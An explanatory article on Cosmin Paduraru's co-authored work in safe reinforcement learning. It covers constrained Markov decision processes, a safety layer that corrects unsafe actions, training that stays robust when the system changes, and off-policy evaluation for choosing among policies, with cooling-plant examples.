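# Cosmin Paduraru's research on deploying learning agents safely

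## The problem of letting an agent learn on a real system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Its best-known successes came in games and simulators, where a bad trial does almost no harm. An agent that loses at Go can start another game. On physical equipment, a bad trial can have real consequences. An agent controlling a large building's cooling may need to learn what happens when it shuts down a chiller, but trying this at the wrong time would let the building heat up. Researchers call trying new actions in order to learn, without causing unacceptable harm, safe exploration.

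Cosmin Paduraru is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who applies reinforcement learning, mostly to run physical systems more efficiently. For his doctorate at McGill University, he studied how to judge a decision-making strategy from data that a different strategy produced (*Off-policy evaluation in Markov decision processes*, 2013). Four strands of his later work also bear on safety. A 2018 paper led by Gal Dalal describes a layer that corrects unsafe actions during learning, and a 2020 paper led by Daniel Mankowitz covers training that accounts for changes in the system. Several papers from 2020 and 2021 are about choosing a policy from logged data. In 2022, a team led by Jerry Luo reported live control of two commercial cooling plants.

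All of these are joint papers, as is every other paper on his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Cosmin Paduraru*, so the results belong to teams of authors. The list runs to May 2025 and ranges from fusion reactors to language models. No title on it concerns AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its users intend, so any opinion on alignment that a reader finds in the papers is the reader's inference.

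### The decision problem and its limits

Every few minutes, the cooling plant's controller receives readings of water temperatures, flow rates, the weather outside, and which chillers are on. These readings make up the state. The controller then picks an action, such as a new target temperature for the chilled water, and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. For an operator who wants a smaller electricity bill, the reward can be the negative of the energy used. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

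Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, a paper that Paduraru co-authored, use the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. In state $s_t$ the agent takes action $a_t$, and the system moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything one needs to predict the next state. A discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The value function gives the total reward that a policy can expect from a given starting state:

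$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest value. Value includes delayed effects that a single reward does not. For example, starting a second chiller may raise power use for the next few minutes but lower it over the afternoon.

Nothing in this objective forbids overheating. An agent with only an energy reward would do best by switching the plant off. The usual remedy in this literature is the constrained Markov decision process, which goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. It adds one or more costs, which the agent must keep under set limits while it maximises reward:

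$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, k$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_{c_i}$ the expected total of cost $i$, and $d_i$ a limit that a person chooses. For the plant, the cost could be 1 at every step when the water is too warm and 0 otherwise.

A limit of this kind applies only on average, so it can allow long violations. Suppose the controller acts every five minutes and the limit allows an expected 25 overheated steps in every 1,000, or about two hours in every three and a half days. A policy that lets the water get too warm for two hours in every such period meets the limit. So does a policy that keeps the water cool enough in nine periods out of ten and overheats it for almost 21 hours in the tenth. The occupants might put up with the first policy, but the second could ruin equipment.

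An engineer who sets a temperature limit usually means a stricter one that holds in every state. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this version as $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[c(s,a)] \le d$ for all $s$, and give the 2018 paper by Dalal, Paduraru and their co-authors as their example. The expectation covers only the policy's random choice of action in that state, so low costs at one time cannot offset high costs at another. Intermediate versions cap the probability that total cost passes some threshold, or the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes.

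### Nine obstacles outside the simulator

Safety limits are only one reason why methods that work in simulation have been slow to reach real equipment. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine reasons, taken from a 2019 paper that Dulac-Arnold led. Safety limits are the fourth, but safety is also part of several others.

| Challenge | On a cooling plant | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from few samples | One plant, slow to respond, yields little data | Direct: trial actions have consequences |
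| Delays | Water warms some time after the action that caused it | Indirect: harm shows late |
| Many state and action variables | Large numbers of sensors and actuators | Slight |
| Limits that the system should never or rarely break | Maximum temperatures | Direct |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Build-up in pipes, worn pumps, faulty sensors | Direct: the plant drifts away from the one the agent learned on |
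| Several objectives, or poorly specified ones | Energy use against wear on machines | Direct: the agent has no reason to protect what the reward omits |
| Fast decisions | A decision every few minutes, so little pressure | Slight here, greater on a robot |
| Learning from fixed logs | Records from the existing controller | Direct: fewer live trials, but few examples of failure |
| Explaining the policy | Operators want to know why a chiller stopped | Indirect: helps to trace errors |

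Dulac-Arnold and colleagues insist that safety limits matter during learning as well as afterwards. Designers often pair a learned controller with a watchdog, a separate program that steps in when something goes wrong. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues want the agent to take account of the limits anyway, because otherwise it may settle on a lazy solution that relies on the watchdog. They also report that industrial logs contain very few safety violations, so an agent that learns from logs sees hardly any examples of what to avoid, and that operators often take safety limits for granted without writing them down. Unwritten limits are the bigger problem for a constrained Markov decision process, because somebody has to specify both the cost and the limit.

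In the paper's experiments, the team trained two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. They then added the difficulties one at a time and together. At the mildest settings, performance stayed close to the best possible when the difficulties were added singly, but fell sharply when they were combined. The combination included delays of three time steps in sensing and acting, some noise, an occasional stuck sensor and a few similar problems, but no safety limits. D4PG's average score fell from 860 to 482 on the cart and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid. DMPO's humanoid score fell from 788 to about 1.

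In a separate test, the reward was a weighted sum of the task score and the number of limits met. The agents soon took the limits into account as their weight rose, but too much weight made the agents worse at the task. These tests used 2020 algorithms on simplified bodies, and they don't estimate how often a real plant would overheat. But the results make it hard to believe that a method that can handle each difficulty separately will handle a plant that has most of them at once.

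### Safe exploration in "Concrete Problems"

Alignment researchers had described the same danger in more general terms four years earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as cases where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. In the third case, the objective is right, but the learning process leads to harm because the agent acts on too little data or on poor data.

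Safe exploration belongs to the last group. An agent that overheats a building because its reward counted only electricity has the wrong objective, whereas one that has the correct temperature limit but breaks it while learning how the chillers respond has failed at safe exploration. The distinction matters for all of Paduraru and his co-authors' work on limits, because their methods start from a limit that somebody has already stated. The 2016 scheme is still used as a starting point. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of its problems with real cases to find what the existing frameworks leave out.

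Amodei and colleagues point out that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy occasionally picks an action at random, and R-max treats untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. More sophisticated methods that follow a consistent exploration plan could do more damage, because carrying out a bad plan can be worse than taking a single random action.

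Engineers often avoid this problem with a hard-coded safeguard. For example, a helicopter that is learning to fly can have a fixed routine that spins up the rotor whenever the ground is too close. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. They doubt that it will work for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, where nobody can list every failure in advance. A cooling plant seems more like the helicopter, since engineers have run chillers for decades and know most of the ways they fail, but the comparison is weaker if operators leave some of their limits unwritten.

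For the harder cases, the 2016 paper reviews six lines of research. Risk-sensitive criteria change the agent's objective from maximising average reward to maximising the worst case, keeping the probability of a very bad result small, or penalising variance. An agent running a plant this way would give up some energy savings to avoid a rare hot afternoon. At the time, the authors knew of no tests of these methods with deep neural networks.

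Demonstrations and simulation both reduce the number of live trials. An agent can start from records of expert behaviour and stray only a little from them. It can also learn in a simulator what is dangerous and then act more cautiously on the real system. Amodei and colleagues expect some real exploration will always be necessary, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly.

In bounded exploration, the agent can act freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited or reversible harm. For example, a quadcopter high above the ground has room to recover from mistakes. If the agent has a model of the system, it can also predict whether an action would take it outside the region. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues is close to this idea. Trusted policy oversight instead allows any action from which a trusted policy could still recover, so a dive is acceptable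 as long as the trusted pilot can pull out of it. For a cooling plant, the obvious trusted policy is the controller that ran the plant before the agent.

The last approach, human oversight, has a person check risky actions before the agent takes them. The agent may explore too much or too fast for anyone to keep up. It would also have to judge which actions need checking, and it would need something safe to do while it waited for an answer. Speed is less of an obstacle in a plant where the agent acts every few minutes than on a robot, but someone would still have to be available to check the actions.

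### Constraints as a common language

Amodei and colleagues also wanted a set of test environments with varied traps that a clever agent could foresee but that would harm a careless one. Three years later, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided one. Its benchmark has 18 simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while it avoids hazards, fragile objects and moving obstacles. A later benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), builds on it.

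Along with the environments, Ray and colleagues proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism for safe exploration. They argued that the obvious alternative, a single reward with a penalty for danger, is weak because nobody can calculate beforehand which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't guarantee safety during training. A limit also suits most safety requirements better, because beyond some point more caution brings no useful gain. For example, water two degrees below the maximum temperature is not meaningfully safer than water one degree below it.

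The argument conflicts with part of the 2016 list, although Dario Amodei is an author of both papers. Ray and colleagues consider risk measures on a single reward inadequate because these mix up the agent's task performance with its safety. They also reject reversibility as a general definition of safety, since it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

Alignment researchers also objected that whoever writes the cost functions can get them wrong as easily as a reward, so constraints would only move the alignment problem elsewhere. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs from human data, using the same techniques that others use to learn rewards. They conjecture that prohibitions should transfer between tasks better than goals, because a rule against hitting people holds whatever the robot is building. The reply is reasonable, but their experiments did not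 test it, since the designers of Safety Gym specified every cost in advance.

The experiments tested whether agents could stay within a limit they had been given: on average, at most 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The most reliable algorithms used a Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty that adjusts itself:

$$\max_{\theta} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\theta) - \lambda \left( J_c(\theta) - d \right)$$

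Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. The weight $\lambda$ grows while the agent exceeds the limit, which penalises unsafe steps more heavily, and shrinks once the agent is safely within it. Across the 18 tasks, the two Lagrangian algorithms cut violations to about 2 or 3 per cent of an unconstrained agent's level, but earned only 24 and 33 per cent of its reward. They earned almost no reward on the tasks with a four-legged robot. Another method, constrained policy optimisation, kept 78 per cent of the reward but also 59 per cent of the violations.

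Those violation figures describe the agents at the end of training. A constrained Markov decision process defines which policies are acceptable, but not how an agent should behave while it is still searching for one. Ray and colleagues therefore also counted unsafe steps throughout training and found that the Lagrangian agents still took about a quarter as many as the unconstrained one. In their view, an agent that neither models its surroundings nor stores past experience must keep running into danger to learn about it. Such an agent controlling a cooling plant would have to overheat the building repeatedly before it learned not to.

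## Keeping within safety limits during learning and after the system changes

The Lagrangian agents in Safety Gym had to break a limit many times before they learned to stay within it. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) aimed for no violations at all, even at the start of learning. They had in mind physical equipment, such as a data centre whose temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed thresholds. On such equipment, a sensor usually measures the dangerous quantity directly, and the quantity changes smoothly.

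When an agent has only a few possible actions, such as switching a chiller on or off, a classifier trained on old records can rule out the unsafe ones. A valve opening can take infinitely many values, so the team instead predicts the next sensor reading with a formula simple enough to solve for the nearest safe action. Fitting the formula requires only records of single steps, each containing a state, an action and the reading that followed. Many older methods for learning safely from logged data need a mathematical description of the behaviour policy, the controller that produced the data. Nobody can supply that description for a plant run by human operators and complicated software.

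### The smallest safe correction

Let $c$ be the current reading, $C$ its limit and $a$ the action, which may have several components. The prediction is

$$c_{\text{next}} \approx c + g(s) \cdot a$$

Here $g(s)$ is a list of sensitivities, one for each component of the action. A neural network computes them from the state, so the size of an action's effect can vary between states. The team fitted the network to logs of random actions by minimising the squared error between predicted and actual readings. Ten hidden neurons were enough for every task.

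When the policy proposes an action $\mu$, the safety layer looks for the closest action that meets the predicted limit:

$$\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \mu \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + g \cdot a \le C$$

A proposal that already meets the limit passes unchanged. Otherwise the closest permitted action lies exactly on the boundary, where the predicted reading equals $C$, and the shortest path to that boundary runs along $g$. The answer must therefore have the form $\mu - \lambda g$ for some positive $\lambda$. Putting this into $c + g \cdot a = C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

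$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g \cdot \mu + c - C}{g \cdot g}\right), \qquad a^* = \mu - \lambda g$$

Suppose a room is at 24 degrees with a limit of 25, and the agent has two controls that save energy but let the room warm up. The sensitivities are $g = (2, 1)$ and the policy outputs $\mu = (0.6, 0.4)$. The predicted temperature is $24 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 25.6$, which is 0.6 too high. Since $g \cdot g = 5$, $\lambda$ is $0.6/5 = 0.12$, and the corrected action is $(0.36, 0.28)$, which brings the predicted temperature to exactly 25. The first control is reduced twice as much as the second because it has twice the effect on temperature.

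With several limits, the layer computes a $\lambda$ for each and applies only the correction with the largest $\lambda$. This gives the exact solution if at most one limit binds at a time. Dalal and colleagues also tried a more flexible network that took the state and action together as input. It corrected unsafe actions, but every decision needed a slow numerical search that could stop at a poor answer, and each limit added a weight to tune.

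### Four simulated tasks

In two of the test tasks, the agent sets the velocity of a ball on a line or in a cube so that it follows a target that jumps every two seconds. In the other two, the agent fires a spaceship's engines to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena without touching the walls. An episode ends when the ball or ship crosses the boundary. For each task, the team pre-trained the layer on 1,000 episodes of random actions, added it to DDPG, a standard algorithm, and repeated the training with 10 random seeds.

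The main alternative was reward shaping, which here meant penalizing the agent for coming too close to a boundary. The team tried six widths for the penalty zone. With every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best width differed between tasks with no clear pattern. The penalty helped somewhat with the ball, but with the spaceship it left the agent with highly negative scores.

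With the safety layer, the team counted no violations in any task with any seed. The agents also learned faster, and in the spaceship tasks only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target. Dalal and colleagues explain that crashes kept ending the other agents' episodes before they found the reward. They see a practical use for the layer in plants where a cautious, less efficient fallback controller already takes over near the limits. The layer would make these expensive takeovers less frequent by reducing the number of unsafe actions proposed.

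The count of zero violations covers less than the paper's stated goal, because the team counted violations only in evaluation episodes, which it ran after each training episode. The count also leaves out the 1,000 random episodes, some of which could end with the ball or ship crossing the boundary, but the paper's discussion describes these logs as "always within operating limits". The agents with reward shaping didn't have this data, so part of the safety layer's advantage comes from data collected at some risk.

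### Where the layer's assumptions fail

On a real plant, the logs would come from the existing controller, since no operator would allow 1,000 rounds of random actions. Dalal and colleagues found that the variety of the actions matters more than the accuracy of the fit. When they held one random action constant through each episode, the network predicted the readings better but the layer worked less well. A controller that always reacts to heat in the same way may produce similarly poor data, because its logs contain no results from other reactions. Logs can also leave out the most dangerous moments. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) gives the example of a person steering a robot remotely, where someone may interrupt the recording just before a collision. The layer could still learn sensitivities from such data, but it would have to extrapolate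 near the limit, where they matter most.

The assumption that only one limit binds at a time suits a ball near a wall but fails when several agents share a space, because each one restricts the others. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) extended the layer to three agents that must not collide, and used a numerical solver in place of the closed form. There were no collisions under normal conditions. In stress tests, the solver found no action that met all the limits in 20.9 per cent of episodes with unsafe starting positions and 56.7 per cent of episodes with random disturbances. A softer version, which allows a violation but penalises its size heavily, always returns an action. It cut collisions during training to about 2 per cent of the unconstrained level in both tests, while the strict version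 cut them to 16 per cent with unsafe starting positions and 58 per cent with disturbances.

Inertia is a harder problem, because a layer that looks only one step ahead can brake too late. If a cart moves one metre per step and its brakes can cut its speed by 0.25 metres per step each time, it needs 1.5 metres to stop. The layer would still let it coast from 1.4 metres to 0.4 metres from a wall, since neither position breaks the limit. Even with full braking, the cart would then move another 0.75 metres and crash.

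Dalal and colleagues deal with this by giving the layer a stricter limit than the real one. In the corridor, the extra margin at each wall was 5 per cent of the width. For the ball it was 10 per cent on each side, which leaves only about half the cube's volume in the three-dimensional task. The spaceship needed its margin more, because the formula predicts no change in the reading when the action is zero, but a ship with its engines off keeps drifting. Choosing a wide enough margin takes some knowledge of how quickly the system can stop, which an engineer probably has for a chiller but may not have for a new robot.

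In *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022), Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig criticise the layer for looking only one step ahead. Their method works out which sequences of actions would stay safe for several steps, then picks the one whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal. Across ten tasks, it averaged 89 per cent fewer violations during training than constrained policy optimisation, one of the algorithms in the Safety Gym tests. It still had 1,169 violations in a car-racing task and 1,861 in a task with obstacles. The method relies on a linear approximation that is accurate only near the current state, which limits how far ahead it can usefully look.

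The problem also affects newer robots that act on images and verbal instructions. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a method that lowered the average safety cost by 1.9 to 57.5 per cent in all six settings tested, while completing almost as many tasks. A more cautious alternative lowered the cost further, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points.

Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, keep a prediction that is linear in the action but add a term for drift and a safety margin based on the model's uncertainty. They also allow each step to use up only a set fraction of the remaining distance to a limit. On three simulated bodies with speed limits, their agents had fewer violations than three standard constrained algorithms, but still had some. The method needed pre-training on a million recorded steps.

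*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the least favourable test of the original layer. On six other tasks, trained agents with the layer were still unsafe on 2.6 to 18.8 per cent of steps. The layer helped a great deal with a four-legged robot that had a speed limit, where unsafe steps fell from 95 to 13 per cent, but hardly at all on a Safety Gym task, where they fell from 5.4 to 5.2 per cent. Zhang's team blames errors in the layer's linear predictions and the fact that it looks only one step ahead. But the test used a safety signal that was 1 when something went wrong and 0 otherwise, whereas the layer was designed for a reading that rises gradually as danger approaches. The results therefore show that the layer is a poor choice for dangers that give no warning, but they are weak evidence of how well it would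 control something like a temperature.

Correcting actions can also make learning harder. In the room example, the proposals $(0.8, 0.5)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$ lead to the same corrected action and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from the reward which was closer to safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing and find it more damaging when the correction is built into the policy, as in Dalal's design, than when it is treated as part of the environment. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, and with suitable remedies both designs can perform well. A reward penalty is a weak way to guarantee safety, but it seems useful for teaching an agent to rely less on the layer.

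### Training for a changed system

The layer also depends on its sensitivities staying correct. Suppose wear on the equipment raises the first sensitivity in the example from 2 to 3. The corrected action $(0.36, 0.28)$ then takes the room to 25.36 degrees, although the layer still predicts 25. Researchers use the term model misspecification for such a difference between the training system and the real one.

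In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) first showed that the problem affects ordinary constrained agents. They trained agents to meet a limit in a simulator, then changed a physical property such as the length of a leg. As the change grew, the agents earned less reward and exceeded the limit by more. The team's solution is meant to produce a policy that will still meet the limit after the system changes. It does not prevent violations during training, which takes place in simulation.

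The method trains against an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, a collection of possible system dynamics, and judges the policy by the worst case for reward and the worst case for cost:

$$\max_{\pi} \, \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi, p) \le \beta$$

Here $J_r(\pi, p)$ and $J_c(\pi, p)$ are the policy's expected total reward and cost when the system follows the dynamics $p$, and $\beta$ is the limit. The worst case for reward and the worst case for cost can be different systems. For example, a heavy pole might be the hardest to swing up, while a light one might be the most likely to break a speed limit. The theory also allows the worst-case dynamics to be different at every step. This makes the calculation manageable, but it is more pessimistic than most real wear would justify.

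As in Safety Gym, a Lagrange multiplier turns the limit into a self-adjusting penalty. Here it responds to the worst-case cost:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\left(\hat{J}_c^{\text{worst}} - \beta\right)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $\hat{J}_c^{\text{worst}}$ is the current estimate of the highest cost in the set. The penalty therefore keeps growing while any system in the set is predicted to exceed the limit, even if the ordinary one does not.

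In practice, the uncertainty set consisted of three simulators for each task, and the agent acted only in the unperturbed one. At each step, the team also computed where the same action would have led in the other two, then updated the agent's estimates using the lowest future reward and the highest future cost among the three next states. For the cart with a pole, the training masses were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the nine test masses ranged from 0.05 to 0.8. For one walking robot, every test value was well outside the training range.

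The team tested four main variants of D4PG and DMPO on six tasks. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had used the same two algorithms. Overshoot is the amount by which the average cost per step exceeds the limit, or zero if the policy stays within the limit. The figures are averages over all the unseen systems.

| Worst case used in training for | D4PG return | D4PG overshoot | DMPO return | DMPO overshoot |
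|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Training for the worst-case reward alone barely reduced the overshoot, so an agent that performs well in a changed system is not necessarily safe. Training for worst-case reward and cost together nearly halved the overshoot and raised the return, although the returns varied a good deal. A milder D4PG variant, which averages the reward over the three simulators but keeps the worst case for cost, did almost as well, with a return of 723 and an overshoot of 0.12. It did worse when the changes were large.

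The remaining overshoot of 0.10 is substantial. The limits were 0.1 for the walking robot, 0.115 for the cart and 0.7 for the four-legged robot, so an overshoot of 0.10 would put the walking robot at twice its permitted cost. In one walking task, however, the robust policies stayed so far below the limit that Mankowitz and colleagues suspect them of being overly cautious. How cautious a policy becomes depends partly on the uncertainty set, which people choose by hand. The team defends this as common practice, since engineers often know which parts are likely to change. A fault that nobody expects, such as a sensor installed the wrong way round, would probably not be in the set.

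Later theory also raises doubts about the multiplier. In an ordinary constrained problem, under mild conditions, some penalty weight gives the same best value as enforcing the limit. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an example with two states and two actions in which no weight does this once the dynamics are uncertain (*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*). They add that multiplier methods might still find the best policy.

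In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) criticise several methods, including that of Mankowitz's team. They prove that gradual policy improvement can get stuck, because a change that increases the reward in one system may raise the cost in another and the two effects can cancel out. They also propose a remedy, but an erratum withdraws its guarantee and reports that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case is very unlikely to exist. These results concern constructed problems and do not contradict the improvement in the experiments, but they do mean that a disappointing robust policy may result from a failed search rather than a limit that is impossible to meet.

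### Dangers that nobody has written down

Both methods assume that someone has already identified a danger, measured it and set a limit on it. The safety layer changes an action based only on its effect on the listed readings. If pump wear is not among them, the layer will allow an action that ruins the pump as long as the room stays cool, and its corrections could increase the wear. Robust training has a similar gap because the uncertainty set varies the dynamics $p$ but not the reward $r$ or the cost $c$. A policy can therefore adapt well to a heavier pole while pursuing the wrong objective.

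Amodei and colleagues worried about wrong objectives and failures that nobody can list in advance. When Luo's team came to control real cooling plants, facility managers had difficulty listing their constraints, even though the equipment was familiar.

Even a danger on the list can be measured in a misleading way. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a simulated racing task in which some agents had much lower safety costs than others. None of them completed any of the route's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes, and cost rose almost in proportion to the distance travelled. The lower costs largely reflected less driving, so choosing an agent by cost alone would have favoured one that hardly moved.

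Some researchers have extended robust training to the objective. Ma and colleagues describe work that trains agents against several candidate rewards learned from human preferences, to guard against errors in any one of them. This comes closer to the alignment problem, but it protects against a forgotten harm only if at least one candidate penalizes that harm.

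## Judging a policy from logged data before it runs

Even with a safety layer and robust training, an operator has to decide which policy to run. The same training algorithm can produce good or useless policies depending on its hyperparameters, which are settings, such as network size and learning rate, chosen before training starts. In a simulator, researchers can train a policy with each setting, test them all and keep the best. Testing them all on a cooling plant would expose the building to every bad policy. The alternative is to judge a policy from data collected while a different policy was running. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it was the subject of Paduraru's doctoral thesis.

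As with the safety layer, the difficulty is that the logs contain no results from actions the behaviour policy never took. Suppose a plant's existing controller always starts a second chiller when the outside temperature reaches 28 degrees, and a new policy would wait until 31. The logs contain no hour at 30 degrees with only one chiller running, so they can't show whether the water would stay cool. A neural network fitted to the logs will still produce an estimate for such an hour, but only by extrapolating from milder weather or from hours with two chillers.

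Logs from a well-run plant are likely to have poor coverage of the actions a new policy would take, because operators have good reason to favor high-reward actions. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied which logging policies make later evaluation most accurate, with recommender systems as their main example. They describe a trade-off between reward and coverage. A logging policy that concentrates on high-reward actions gives less noisy estimates, but it may miss actions that the new policy would take.

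### Fitted Q evaluation

Paduraru and his co-authors mostly use a method called fitted Q evaluation. It learns a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the policy $\pi$. Unlike training, evaluation never changes it.
2. Take a batch of logged steps, each with a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
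3. For each step, work out which action $\pi$ would take in $s'$, and compute the target $y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$.
4. Adjust $Q$ so that its prediction for $s$ and $a$ moves closer to $y$, then repeat with another batch.
5. After many updates, average $Q(s_0, \pi(s_0))$ over the starting states in the logs.

Suppose a logged step used 3 units of energy, so its reward is $-3$, and the current estimate for the new policy's next action is $-20$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is $-22.8$. If the logs never contain that next action, the network's estimate may be wrong, say $-10$, and the target becomes $-12.9$. The next updates then spread the error to the states that lead there. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the same problem in training from logs, where a policy may choose actions that the data barely covers.

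Importance sampling, an older approach, instead weights each logged sequence by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the policy that collected the data. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of 20 logged actions, that sequence gets a weight of about a million.

### Choosing among 256 policies

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such estimates are good enough to choose a policy. They used ten simulated tasks: four standard control problems, four tasks for a robotic arm, and two in which a humanoid has to get through a corridor or over gaps using camera images. For each task they trained 256 policies from the same logs, varying the hyperparameters and using three algorithms:

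- Behaviour cloning (64 policies) imitates the logged actions.
- Critic regularized regression, or CRR (128 policies), also imitates them, but gives more weight to actions with high estimated value.
- D4PG (64 policies) picks whichever action has the highest estimated value, whether or not it resembles anything in the logs.

The team then estimated each policy's value twice, once with the value function learned during training and once with a new one learned by fitted Q evaluation. To find the true values, they ran each policy in the simulator for 100 episodes.

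An operator who wants the best policy needs the right order more than accurate values. Rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 for the same order to $-1$ for the reverse. Regret at $k$ supposes that the operator can try the $k$ policies with the highest estimates and keep the best of them. It is the gap between that policy's true value and the true value of the best policy in the whole set. The following made-up example has four policies and two evaluators:

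| Policy | True value | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| B | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| C | 60 | 85 | 85 |
| D | 30 | 50 | 130 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Regret at 1 | | 10 | 60 |
| Regret at 2 | | 0 | 10 |

Evaluator X overestimates the value of every policy, but this does little harm because it only swaps A and B in the ranking. Evaluator Y differs from X in just one estimate, but it ranks the worst policy first.

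The values learned during training were too high on all ten tasks. D4PG's were the furthest off, followed by CRR's and then behaviour cloning's. The result resembled evaluator Y's on the humanoid tasks, where D4PG appeared to produce the best policy but actually produced the worst. A likely reason is that an algorithm searching for the highest estimate often finds an action whose value it has overestimated.

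Fitted Q evaluation considerably reduced the overestimation for all three algorithms. The rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks for behaviour cloning and CRR, and regret at 5 was often close to zero, but the rank correlation remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. Paine and colleagues therefore recommend training with an algorithm that keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour, re-evaluating the trained policy with fitted Q evaluation, and ranking policies by their average estimated value over starting states, which worked better than the three other summaries they tried.

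The experiments took place only in simulation, because finding the true values of so many policies on physical machines would be difficult. Paine and colleagues didn't study how to tell whether a set of logs is large enough, or how the policy that produced the logs affects the ranking. The second question matters for a plant because the logs for most of the tasks came from agents at every stage of training and included failures, whereas industrial logs rarely include failures.

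The evaluator has its own hyperparameters, and the team had no general method for setting them. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation. Their remedy compares candidate value functions in pairs, and on some tasks with discrete actions it needed a twentieth of the data that fitted Q evaluation did. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) still describes tuning as a central challenge, because nobody can check a value estimate directly against held-out logs.

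### How much data a choice can require

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, picking the best policy is no easier than measuring how good each one is. They show that any reliable selection method can also be used to measure a policy's value. Suppose that value is between 0 and 100, and the task is changed to start with a choice between taking a fixed reward and stopping, or continuing under the policy. If the selection method picks the policy over a reward of 50 but picks a reward of 75 over the policy, the policy's value is probably between 50 and 75. Repeating this with other rewards can narrow the range as far as one likes.

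Known limits on evaluation therefore apply to selection too. In the worst case, the number of logged episodes needed grows at least in proportion to $A^{H-1}$, where $A$ is the number of possible actions and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. With two actions, each extra step doubles that minimum. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions in a day-long episode, so no plant could collect enough data for the worst case.

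Real plants are much more regular than the problems in such proofs. Liu and colleagues note that fitted Q evaluation needs far less data if the logs cover what every candidate policy would do and the network can represent the values. In their tests on two simple control tasks with good coverage, fitted Q evaluation chose good policies. On logs from two Atari games, where they did not control the coverage, neither fitted Q evaluation nor their own method consistently beat a random choice. So the high correlations Paine's team found are encouraging mainly for logs as varied as theirs.

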